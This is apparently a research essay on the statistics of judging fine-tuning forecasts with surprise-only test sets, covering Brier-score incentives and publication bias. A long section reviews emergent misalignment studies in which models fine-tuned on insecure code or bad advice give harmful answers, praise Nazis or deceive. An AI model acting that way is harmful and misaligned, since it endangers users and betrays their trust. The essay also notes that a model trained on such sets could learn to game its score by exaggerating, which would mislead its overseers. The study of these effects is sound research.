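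There is a simple formula for this apparent bias. If a calibrated forecaster gives a run the probability *p*, the run has a chance *p* of being among the surprises. The average forecast over the surprises is therefore the mean of *p*² divided by the mean of *p*. Writing *b* for the base rate and *V* for the variance of the forecasts over all runs, this comes to

*b* + *V*/*b*.

For B it is 0.05 + 0.0136/0.05, or 0.32. For A, whose forecasts do not vary, it is the base rate of 0.05. It reaches 1 only when every forecast is either 0 or 1 and always correct. Honest, calibrated forecasters without perfect foresight will therefore always seem to have underestimated the surprising results. At a given base rate, the less their forecasts vary from run to run, the larger the underestimate will seem.

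### Rewards for exaggeration

The Brier score no longer rewards honest forecasts when the test set contains only surprises. Every case had a surprising result, so forecasters score best by putting the probability of a surprise at 100%, whatever the fine-tuning data looks like. A forecaster who is sure that a run has a 5% chance of a surprise gets a worse score for reporting 5% than for reporting 100%.

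A partly selected set causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose that the scorer gives each surprising run *w* times the weight of an ordinary one. For a run whose real probability of a surprise is *p*, the forecaster then gets the best expected score by stating

*f* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

This is the yes-or-no version of a more general result that Lerch and colleagues use to explain the dilemma. If a test combines the 50 surprises in the example with 50 random picks from the 950 ordinary runs, each surprising run counts for 19 times as much as it should. With *w* = 19, the best answer for a run with a real probability of 5% is 50%. Adding some ordinary results to a list of famous ones therefore helps, but it doesn't restore honest forecasting unless the scorer also corrects the proportions with sampling weights.

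Human forecasters already face incentives like these. Tichy describes a pundit who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody notices the false alarms while the economy does well, and when a crisis comes, the pundit gets television interviews and sells books. Missing a disaster can bring a much more serious penalty. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people in 2009. The scientists won their appeal, but a seismologist who remembers the case has a strong reason to announce danger in quiet years too.

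A surprise-only test set can rank the wrong forecasters highest even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal to argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of their research, people who make such predictions are more likely to overreact to signals. Someone who expects every signal to lead to something extreme will be right on the few occasions when one does. Lerch and colleagues report that, in the Wall Street Journal data, forecasters who did well on the extreme cases tended to do worse on the full set.

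A company that used a surprise-only set to choose a tool for screening fine-tuning data would tend to buy the tool that raises the most alarms. If it also trained a language model to minimize its Brier score on such a set, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to assign a high probability to a strange result for every dataset.

A surprise-only test set rewards blind exaggeration less when the forecaster has to say which surprising result will occur. C can say "90% surprising" without knowing anything, but that doesn't let it predict that training on bird names will make a model act as if it were the 19th century. Some incentive to exaggerate remains, because a forecaster who knows that every case is a surprise will still score better by ruling out the expected result and dividing its probability among the unexpected ones.

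### What the famous results can still show

The objection is right that a score on the famous results is very weak evidence of how predictable fine-tuning is overall, but this does not mean that fine-tuning is predictable. Forecasters may also have been wrong about some of the runs missing from the list, in ways too undramatic to become famous. For example, everyone may have expected a run to raise accuracy by ten points when it raised it by two.

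Studies that did not select for surprise also give some reason for pessimism. Hunter and colleagues measured how training towards each trait affected the others and concluded that generalization is hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the measured effects of fine-tuning on examples. Chen and colleagues asked leading language models for forecasts and checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. The rates ranged from 48% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. So people may be right to conclude from the famous list that generalization is hard to predict, but these results are much better evidence for that than the list is.

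The ranking of forecasters does not always reverse. When Lerch and colleagues repeated their simulation with a larger knowable part and less chance, the perfect forecast still ranked first, even on the extreme observations. Likewise, in the 1,000 runs, a forecaster who gave 99% to each of the 50 surprises and 1% to everything else would score 0.0001 on the surprises and beat C both there and overall. C can win only if the best available forecaster is unsure about the surprising runs. Critics who say that the famous list puts the worst forecaster first are therefore conceding that those results were hard to foresee. They can still argue that most other runs are easy to predict, as 900 of the 1,000 were for B.

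The set's scores become more useful if the base rate is known from another source. Multiplying the base rate by the surprise-only score gives a lower limit for the Brier score on all runs, because the ordinary runs can only add to the total error. For A, the limit is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, close to the true score of 0.0475. For B, the limit is 0.024 and the true score is 0.034. For C, the limit is 0.0005 but the true score is 0.77, so a low limit is not evidence of skill.

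If a random sample of ordinary runs shows how often each forecaster raises false alarms, the list can show how often each one catches surprises. If two screening tools both flag 6% of ordinary datasets, but one catches 40 of the 50 surprises and the other catches 10, the difference is meaningful. Among forecasters known to be calibrated on the whole population, the one with the higher average forecast on the surprises is better at telling risky runs from safe ones, as the formula above implies. But calibration has to be checked on other data, because nobody can check it on a set in which every case had a surprising result.

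Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only real remedy is to evaluate forecasts on all available cases. The cases need not count equally, since weighted scoring rules can emphasize extreme events without rewarding exaggerated forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends this idea to single-number forecasts.

A surprise-only set can also test whether a forecaster can predict which surprise a dataset will produce. Suppose the forecaster is told that training on old bird names had a strange effect, and has to choose between a model that behaves as though it were living in the 19th century, one that brings every conversation round to birds, and one that refuses to discuss modern science. Knowing that the effect was strange isn't enough to identify the right answer. A forecaster that kept choosing correctly across many such cases,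 without having read about any of them, would know something about how models generalize, but its score wouldn't measure how often strange effects occur.

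## The view that the famous results were less surprising or less robust than reported

A test set built only from surprising results assumes that informed people did not expect any of them and that they would all replicate. Sceptics have questioned both assumptions. Emergent misalignment is the best case for examining their objections, because its discoverers surveyed other researchers before publishing and several groups have since repeated the experiment.

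### The insecure-code experiment

Owain Evans, research lead at the non-profit Truthful AI, described the experiment in a 2025 podcast interview with Filan. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user who seems to be a novice asks for code, such as a script to copy a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and no warning. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single pass through these examples, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. When a user complained of boredom, the model sometimes suggested taking a lot of sleeping pills. When asked for a guest list for a dinner with historical figures, it sometimes named leading Nazis.

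The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a longer, pre-registered list. The original GPT-4o gave practically none in thousands of attempts. The fine-tuned model was also inconsistent, and might invite Nazis to dinner on one attempt and Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next.

The gap between 20% and 6% is a small example of the problem with a surprise-only test set. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The pre-registered list has 48 questions, which cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The eight questions are good evidence that the effect exists,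 since the original model hardly ever gave such answers to them, but poor evidence of how often a user would encounter it.

To find out what caused the effect, the researchers trained GPT-4o on several other datasets:

- **Secure code.** The requests were almost identical, but the assistant wrote normal, safe code. At most 1% or 2% of this model's answers were misaligned, which Evans thinks could be the slight randomness that any narrow training produces.
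- **Insecure code on request.** The user asked for code with a security hole, for example to use in a computer security class. Evans told Qureshi, in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that the misalignment mostly went away, though some could remain under particular conditions.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** This training produced a "jailbroken" model, which gives dangerous information when a user asks for it. It rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests.

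These comparisons make it unlikely that fine-tuning simply damaged the model or only removed its habit of refusing. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming a user who doesn't know about it.

The team came across this result while studying whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. Evans suggested insecure code as another example. The resulting model could describe itself as writing vulnerable code, but it also gave itself a low score when the researchers asked how aligned it was. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, wondered whether it was really misaligned and started asking it unrelated questions. Evans was sceptical at first and suspected that the fine-tuning had broken the model.

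### What researchers expected

Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers. Evans told Qureshi that the team asked people to predict the result without revealing that it had already been found, and that people did not expect it. Announcing the paper in February 2025, Evans said the respondents had rated how surprising each result would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

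Including alternatives alongside the real results makes the survey much more informative. Cautious respondents might call any odd-sounding result surprising, and we couldn't detect this if the survey asked only about the real results. The alternatives let us check whether people found the real results more surprising.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* calls this a pre-registered survey of experts, while Evans calls it "a little survey". It is good evidence that the result was surprising, but not of how surprising it was. Evans's accounts don't give the number of respondents or their average ratings. A rating of surprise is also not a probability, so we can't compute a Brier score from the answers or tell whether the typical respondent would have given the result a 1% or a 15% chance.

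Some of the surprise may also come from nobody having thought to ask the question. Filan told Evans that he would not have thought to test for this. But the survey respondents were given the question and still didn't expect the result.

### Simulator theory and hindsight

Some people now say the result should have been obvious. Their argument draws on simulator theory, which a writer using the name Janus set out in a 2022 essay. The theory treats the helpful assistant as one of many characters that a language model can imitate, as does the related, later persona selection model of Marks and colleagues.

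Both theories attribute the insecure-code result to the training making the assistant more malicious in general. Incompetence would be a poor explanation, because the assistant makes only one kind of mistake, 6,000 times. The argument also explains the controls, because an assistant doesn't need to be malicious to write insecure code that a user has asked for. Evans gave Filan a similar explanation as an intuition, after the result was known.

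Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. People usually can't detect this bias by introspection, because the explanation does seem obvious to them. A better check is to look for predictions written down beforehand.

Simulator theory does poorly on this check. One of its advocates concedes that nobody guided by the theory published the result before Betley's team came across it. The advocate points instead to an essay of their own from more than a year before the paper, in which they warned that models had already learned every manipulative trick in their training text, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would strengthen any trick that fooled the people scoring it. The warning was sensible and deserves some credit for treating bad behaviour as a general problem, but predicting that training will strengthen rewarded bad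 behaviour is different from predicting that training on insecure code will make a model admire Nazis.

The same advocate asked two of the researchers whether the theory had guided them. Both said the team knew Janus's essay but had not been applying it, and that the results had surprised them. So people who knew the theory and were running the right experiments still did not predict the results.

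Another problem is that the theory could have explained other outcomes equally well. The advocate lists several characters who might repeatedly put security holes in code, including a spy, an assistant preparing examples for a professor's security course, and an internet troll. The spy would behave impeccably elsewhere to avoid discovery, and the assistant would have no reason to misbehave. Only the troll would produce the outrageous answers, and the advocate gives the troll a probability of no more than about 20%. If GPT-4o had remained polite on every other subject, simulator theorists could have said it was simulating the spy or the assistant.

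The survey is the only evidence of what informed people expected at the time, and it supports the claim that emergent misalignment was surprising in early 2025. The theory may still be correct, and it may be very useful for predicting the next result. Anyone who thinks so can test this by recording predictions now.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The original finding has held up in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of the model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared them on six tests. The insecure-code version did worse on all six, by 23 percentage points on deception and by 13 on a new set of 240 sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Newer models may be more susceptible. Evans recalled that the rate of misaligned answers to the eight selected questions rose from 20% to something like 60% when the team used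 GPT-4.1.

Other models gave much weaker results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with two random seeds each, and counted the effect as present when the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. Three more showed it with only one seed. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap on a scale of 0 to 10 was 0.99 with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was highly significant.

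They also found that emergent misalignment usually appears late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, there was almost no misalignment until step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artefact of training for too long. But it is still a side effect of the fine-tuning. A developer would have to know when to stop training to avoid it, and a forecaster would need to know the number of steps to predict it.

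Soligo, Turner and colleagues think that the weak results come from the insecure-code data and that the effect itself is robust. In their earlier experiments, the best open model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Replacing the code with harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports raised misalignment to as much as 40%, with more than 99% of answers coherent. All nine models they tried, including one with only half a billion parameters, became misaligned on all three datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for four more models, even those that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI during their original training.

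Soligo and colleagues also offer a reason for the effect. A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or by becoming harmful only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution. To get the narrow one, the researchers had to penalise changes to the model's behaviour on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better, withstood more random disturbance of the model's weights, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text. Like the explanation from simulator theory, this one came after the result, but it rests on measurements that researchers can repeat on a new dataset.

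Critics reply that these experiments test something different, because bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is to either. Soligo and Turner's group answers that recommending the wrong vitamin is still far from telling someone to murder their husband. Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters for a test set. Training on bad advice produces the effect most reliably, but informed people would probably have found that version least surprising. Insecure code, which made the result famous, often fails to produce the effect in open models.

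Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) present what sounds like the strongest challenge in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, reproducing the effect. About 40 safe examples removed the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, which made it look as though a little good data could make a model immune.

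The immunity turned out to be an artefact of the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Their evidence supports this for claims about how easily a model recovers. It gives much less reason to doubt that the misalignment occurs, because the difference in length explains the sudden recovery and not the original misalignment. They also found that a sudden turn in the model's weights, which Turner's group had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably coincide with the change in behaviour.

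### Problems with the usual measurement

Most of these studies measure misalignment by having a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misalignment therefore depends on the questions, the judge and the two cut-offs.

This method can overcount misalignment. One group fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary datasets, such as customer support and database queries, and then read the answers that the judge had marked as misaligned. Some were written as database queries, and others were in the style of the fiction the model had been trained on. One gave wrong information about electrical outlets, apparently because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The group then told the judge what the training data contained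 and asked it to ignore such cases. The measured rates of misalignment fell sharply, though traces remained.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on harmless but unusual preferences and tested them on the eight selected questions. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. Another group had reported 4.0% for a model trained on insecure code. Gupta and colleagues describe their result as emergent misalignment from harmless data. They may be right, or this test may give a rate of about 5% for any model with odd training. The second explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, where secure code produced 1% or 2% and insecure code 20%, but it is a serious possibility for the smaller rates in open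 models.

The method can also undercount misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 test items for each. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight selected questions, but their rate of discriminatory answers had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Across all the models and datasets, the misalignment rate on the selected questions was a good guide to the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. In particular, it often missed deception.

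### Consequences for the answer key

A test set needs an answer key, a list of recorded outcomes used to score the forecasts. For emergent misalignment, the obvious entry, "yes, the model became broadly misaligned", is correct for GPT-4o but leaves out most of the factors that determine the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether more than 10% of GPT-4o's answers will be misaligned after training on insecure code. The answer is yes on the eight selected questions and no on the 48 pre-registered ones. A forecaster who gives yes an 80% probability gets a squared error of 0.04 with the first list and 0.64 with the second. If the test doesn't specify which list applies, the score mostly measures whether the forecaster guessed which one the scorer would use.

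If an effect appears with only half of random seeds, the best possible forecast for a run is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the effect appears. The Llama model with one significant seed out of two may be such a case, though two seeds are too few to tell. An answer key based on a single run would record "yes" or "no", and a forecaster who was overconfident in that answer would score best. If researchers are more likely to publish runs that show the effect, the recorded answer will usually be "yes".

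The entry may also be true of the famous model but false of most others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 17% chance that insecure code will consistently misalign an open model. This matches Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, where two of 12 models showed the effect, and the forecaster's Brier score over all 12 is 0.14. If the test includes only one of the two models that showed the effect, the score is 0.69. Similarly, the researchers who answered the survey were wrong about GPT-4o but would have been right about most of the open models that people tried later.

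Short lists make this worse. If a forecaster says 90% and a correction changes the entry from "yes" to "no", the squared error for that item rises from 0.01 to 0.81. On a list of five famous results, that worsens the Brier score by 0.16, which could easily change who comes first. With 426 cases, the size of Chen and colleagues' collection, the same correction would change the score by less than 0.002.

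A surprise-only set also tends to collect faulty entries, like exam questions with wrong official answers. Removing every disputed item would help only a little, because people dispute results they have tried to repeat, so an item with no known problems may be one that nobody has checked.

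## How strongly publishing favours surprising results

The damage from a test set of only surprising results depends partly on how many ordinary results never reach the people who compile it. The publication filter is the series of steps that determines which results reach readers. Social scientists have measured parts of this filter in their own fields. There is less evidence about fine-tuning research, and the filter may remove some surprising results as well as ordinary ones.

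### Where results drop out

Selection starts before any training, when researchers decide what to try. Few teams would run an experiment to confirm that a model trained on French recipes writes French recipes, so the most predictable results are largely missing from research. Researchers' choice of what to test can also hide surprising results. If Betley had asked the insecure-code model only about code, the run would have looked ordinary.

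If everyone expected the result of a fine-tuning run, the researcher may record it only in a private log. A null result takes more work to report, because the researcher has to rule out a bug or a badly chosen setting before claiming that the data had no effect. Lee (2026) makes a similar point in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* about preliminary computational experiments that do not converge, where the cause may be an implementation choice rather than a scientific fact.

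Referees and editors then decide what to accept, and readers decide what to cite, teach and put on lists. Readers can still overlook a published result at this last step. Leaderboards, which rank machine learning systems by score, are a formal version of this step. According to *MetaLead* (2026), existing leaderboard datasets include only the best-performing results. *MetaLead* also records negative outcomes, failed variations and ablations (experiments that remove one component of a system). People who list striking fine-tuning results select in a similar way, but by surprise instead of score.

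The steps don't always come in this order. Emergent misalignment had dozens of citations as a preprint before *Nature* accepted the paper.

### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose researchers complete 1,000 fine-tuning runs and 50 of the results (5%) are surprising. They publish 40% of the surprising results (20) and 2% of the 950 ordinary ones (19). A surprising result is then 20 times as likely to be published as an ordinary one, and 51% of the published results are surprising. Someone who read all 39 papers might conclude that about half of fine-tuning runs give surprising results, when the actual rate is 5%.

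In general, if the base rate of surprising results is *b* and a surprising result is *w* times as likely to appear, the surprising share of published results is

*wb* / (*wb* + 1 − *b*).

| Times as likely to appear (*w*) | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21% | 56% |
| 20 | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| 50 | 34% | 72% | 93% |

If 5% of all results are surprising, they make up 21% of the results that pass a filter favouring them by 5 to 1, and 72% if the filter favours them by 50 to 1. The ratios at successive steps multiply, so three steps that each favour surprising results by 2.7 to 1 together favour them by about 20 to 1, without gross bias by anyone.

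### Filters that researchers have measured

Measuring the filter directly requires a full list of the studies that researchers carried out, including the unpublished ones. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) had such a list for *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*. It came from a programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that ran survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. The programme first reviewed each proposal for quality and checked that the sample would be large enough. The three researchers traced 221 of its experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and emailing the experimenters when they found none.

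They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| | Experiments | Written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results | 91 | 87 (96%) | 56 (62%) |
| Null results | 48 | 17 (35%) | 10 (21%) |

Strong results were about three times as likely to be published, and almost all of the difference arose before any journal was involved. Among experiments that were written up, 64% of those with strong results and 59% of those with null results were published, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Editors may still favour strong results, because researchers may write up only the null results they expect editors to like. But a reform aimed only at editors would have missed most of the results that went unpublished.

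Nudge trials suggest stronger selection. A nudge is a small change, such as a simpler letter, meant to get more people to do something like renew a savings plan. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials from two large American "nudge units", teams that run such trials for government agencies. The units had kept records of every trial. Their nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in comparable trials from academic journals. In a statistical model, selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70% of the gap, and differences between the nudges themselves accounted for most of the rest.

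In the working-paper version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that a trial without a statistically significant result was only a tenth as likely to appear in a journal as a trial with one. The standard error was as large as the estimate, so trials with significant results could be as little as about 3 times as likely to appear, or much more than 10 times. A cruder check also suggests that journals favour significant results. Nine of the journal papers had a best result somewhat above the usual threshold for significance, and only two had one somewhat below it.

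A third measurement uses registered reports, which are studies that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. If both groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely as a negative one to appear in a standard paper. That figure probably overstates how strongly publishing favours positive results, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and because standard papers leave more room to try several analyses and report the one that worked.

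If surprising results were 3, 10 or 30 times as likely to be published as other results, a base rate of 5% would become a published share of 14%, 34% or 61%. But all three measurements are of positive or statistically significant results, which aren't necessarily surprising.

### Significant results and surprising results

In Franco and colleagues' data, a strong result was one that the researchers had predicted. The null results went against their hypotheses, so many of the unpublished experiments may have surprised the researchers more than the published ones did.

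In *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues asked 480 economists to read four descriptions of invented studies and estimate the chance that a particular journal would publish each one. In one study, an $8,000 grant raised the share of poor students who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 1.1 in the other, the null result. Both versions had the same sample size and standard error. Across all the studies, the economists gave null results a 14.1-point lower chance of publication. Some descriptions included a forecast from experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, which made the null result surprising, the economists' estimates fell by a further 6.3 points.

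These are beliefs about what journals do, not records of their decisions, though editors and doctoral students gave much the same answers. At least in economics, researchers seem to think that a dramatic effect helps a paper and that a surprising failure to find one hurts it, which is evidence against the simple idea that publishing favours anything unexpected.

If the same is true of fine-tuning, the literature will contain too many dramatic effects and too few surprising nulls. A team might train a model to be honest about its mistakes in coding, confidently expect this to carry over to medical advice, find that it doesn't, and move on without publishing the result. The reversal curse shows that a surprising null can become famous, but it was unusually clear-cut. Suppose 2% of runs produce dramatic surprises, 3% produce surprising nulls, and the rest produce ordinary results. If dramatic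 surprises are 20 times as likely to be published as ordinary results, and surprising nulls are half as likely, surprises will make up about 30% of published results. Only about one in 28 of those published surprises will be a null, even though three in five of the surprises that occurred were nulls. A test set built from this literature would exaggerate how often surprises occur and understate how many of them are nulls.

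Journals have good reason to favour surprising results when readers' time is limited. In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) model a journal that wants to help the public choose a policy, where publishing any study has a downside, such as drawing attention away from other studies. A result that leaves the policy unchanged has this downside and no immediate benefit, so the journal should publish results that are far enough from prior belief to change what people do. They also prove that if the chance of publication depends on the finding in any way, the usual estimates from published studies become biased. A journal can therefore serve its readers well and still produce a literature that is unsuitable for measuring how predictable results are.

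Ordinary results gain some value when Frankel and Kasy add to their model a later period in which more evidence arrives. Publishing a precise null result can stop people from overreacting to a noisy result later. In fine-tuning, a record of narrow datasets that did nothing could help a developer decide whether to believe one alarming run.

### The *Nature* referee reports

*Nature* published the referee reports and the researchers' replies for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, its version of the insecure-code paper. These documents are direct evidence of how surprise affects the way people receive a fine-tuning result.

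Referee 1 gave several reasons for thinking the work significant, the first being that the step from insecure code to hatred of humans was "very surprising". The referee also remarked that the finding was "only one of very many possible results" about which training data generalizes to which behaviour. The other possible results are essential for estimating a base rate, but they matter much less when judging whether to publish one paper. Referee 1 recommended acceptance after the revision, adding that the amount of follow-up work was a further sign of the paper's importance.

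Referee 2 was much less impressed. In the first report, the referee described the result as an unexpected generalization effect, original but of questionable significance. By the second round, the referee no longer thought it surprising. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests. The referee argued that one could therefore expect a narrow dataset to remove refusals in general, and that the paper's scientific value seemed to rest entirely on being a "surprise discovery". The referee's other complaints included the lack of an explanation, the lack of tested defences and the word "emergent".

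The researchers replied that refusing harmful requests differs from giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Results from their jailbroken control model support this. They also said that experienced researchers had found the result surprising, and pointed to 72 citations in a little over seven months. When Referee 2 asked for more test questions, they answered that the exact size of the effect was not that important, because the paper's main contribution was to show that the effect exists.

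Both referees treated surprise as relevant to the paper's value, but they disagreed about whether this result was surprising. This is consistent with publishing favouring surprising results, but we can't estimate how strongly from the reports on one accepted paper. We would need to know what happened to similar experiments in which the model stayed polite, and most of those probably never reached a referee.

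### Unpublished results in machine learning

Recent work on machine learning describes the same problem but does not measure its full extent. The governance paper *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and attributes this to rejection, the time needed to write them up and the lack of citations. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of the traditional method. The success rate is suspiciously high, but the review started from published articles, so it cannot show how many failures are missing.

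Machine learning researchers can publish null results as preprints or forum articles without persuading an editor. *Reproducibility* also mentions a conference workshop that ran a competition for debunking common beliefs about deep learning, and Qiu's group wrote up its failed search for surprising cases. These outlets probably make the bias against null results weaker than in psychology or economics, but Franco and colleagues' correspondence suggests they wouldn't remove it. They had detailed explanations from 26 researchers who never wrote up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and an outlet without an editor might have changed their minds. Nine had given priority to other work, and such an outlet would do little to change that. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

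Easy publishing also moves the selection to a later step. Lee reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received about 7,000 submissions in 2024 and nearly 20,000 for 2026. Nobody reads 20,000 papers, so readers rely more on citations and lists to choose among them. Even campaigners for null results expect them to remain a minority. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) holds that most published work should be about something else.

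Referees, however, may reject results they don't believe. A very strange result is more likely than an ordinary one to come from a bug, so a careful referee will want more evidence for it, and some true but bizarre findings may never be accepted. Acceptance could therefore favour surprising but believable results more strongly than the most extreme ones, though a bizarre result that does get published is still very likely to end up on a list of famous results.

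Selective publication can also mislead forecasters. When DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, mostly researchers and practitioners, to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials, the median answer was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure. People who worked in nudge units, and had seen trials that never reached a journal, gave a median of 1.95 points. Language models learn about experiments largely from text that people chose to publish, and *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias becomes part of their training data. Lee proposes testing this by asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but has not run the test. A model that learned about fine-tuning from famous papers might expect surprising results too often.

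### Why selected effects shrink

The filter distorts the size of effects as well as their frequency. A measured effect is the true effect plus some luck. Results that stand out tend to have been helped by luck, which is zero on average when someone repeats the experiment, so the second measurement tends to be smaller. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out that this upward bias in the first measurement does not require any flaw in the statistical or experimental methods.

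We can calculate the expected shrinkage if true effects and luck both follow a normal distribution. Let *m* be the average true effect across all the experiments, *T* the variance of the true effects and *L* the variance of the luck. For an experiment with a measured effect of *x*, the expected result of a repetition is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *T* / (*T* + *L*).

Frankel and Kasy use the same formula for how far a reader should move from a prior belief after seeing a published estimate.

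Suppose that narrow datasets raise the rate of misaligned answers by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to a single run. Then *T* is 9 and *L* is 16. A run that shows a rise of 12 points should show about 5.6 when repeated. If the 12 points were instead an average over four seeds, *L* would be 4 and the expected result on repetition would be about 8.9. Results below the average should rise on repetition for the same reason, so a complete collection of experiments has no overall bias, but a literature that includes only the high results overstates the effects on average.

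Real effects may be far from normally distributed. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single normal distribution fitted the nudge units' trials badly. Two groups fitted better, with effects centred on 0.34 points in 78% of trials and on 5.10 points in the rest. Fine-tuning could easily be similar, with many datasets having almost no effect beyond their subject and a few having a large one. A large, precisely measured result probably belongs to the second group. The simple formula would shrink it too much, so we can't assume that every famous effect is mostly luck.

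The nudge units' own publications show that precise measurement can prevent the inflation even when selection is strong. Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 trials as academic papers, and trials with significant results seemed to be heavily over-represented among them. Yet the average effect in those 16 was 0.97 points, compared with 1.4 for all 126. The typical nudge-unit trial had about 10,000 people in each group, compared with 484 in the journals' trials, so chance could inflate the estimates only slightly.

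Running more seeds and asking more questions would make the effects recorded in a fine-tuning test set more accurate, but it would not recover the unpublished runs. The number of these runs is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured how strongly publication favours surprising results in fine-tuning studies. When half of the published results in an area are surprising, the share among all results could be 17% if surprising results are 5 times as likely to be published as unsurprising ones, or 2% if they are 50 times as likely.

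## How well forecasts do on fine-tuning runs not chosen for surprise

Researchers can avoid the publication filter by choosing the runs before they see any results and scoring forecasts on all of them. Several groups nearly did this in 2026. If forecasters do well on such runs, the famous results have made fine-tuning look harder to predict than it is. If they do badly, the objection to surprise-only test sets is still sound but makes little practical difference.

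### Twenty-four traits and 240 runs

The most systematic evidence on side effects is the spillover study that Hunter and colleagues published in October 2026. They chose the 24 traits for their relevance to psychology or AI safety, including agreeableness, risk-taking, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
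- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples of the trait
- reinforcement learning, with a reward for showing the trait

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, an open assistant model with 9 billion parameters; the base model that its developer started from; and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers used all four methods on the Qwen assistant and three on each of the others, for a total of 240 runs.

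The study excluded 24 runs in which the target trait hardly changed, including ten of the 72 fine-tuning runs. For example, training on 50 neurotic answers did not make any of the three models appreciably more neurotic. Excluding these runs makes sense in a study of side effects, but it leaves out one possible kind of surprise, because many people would have expected the training to work.

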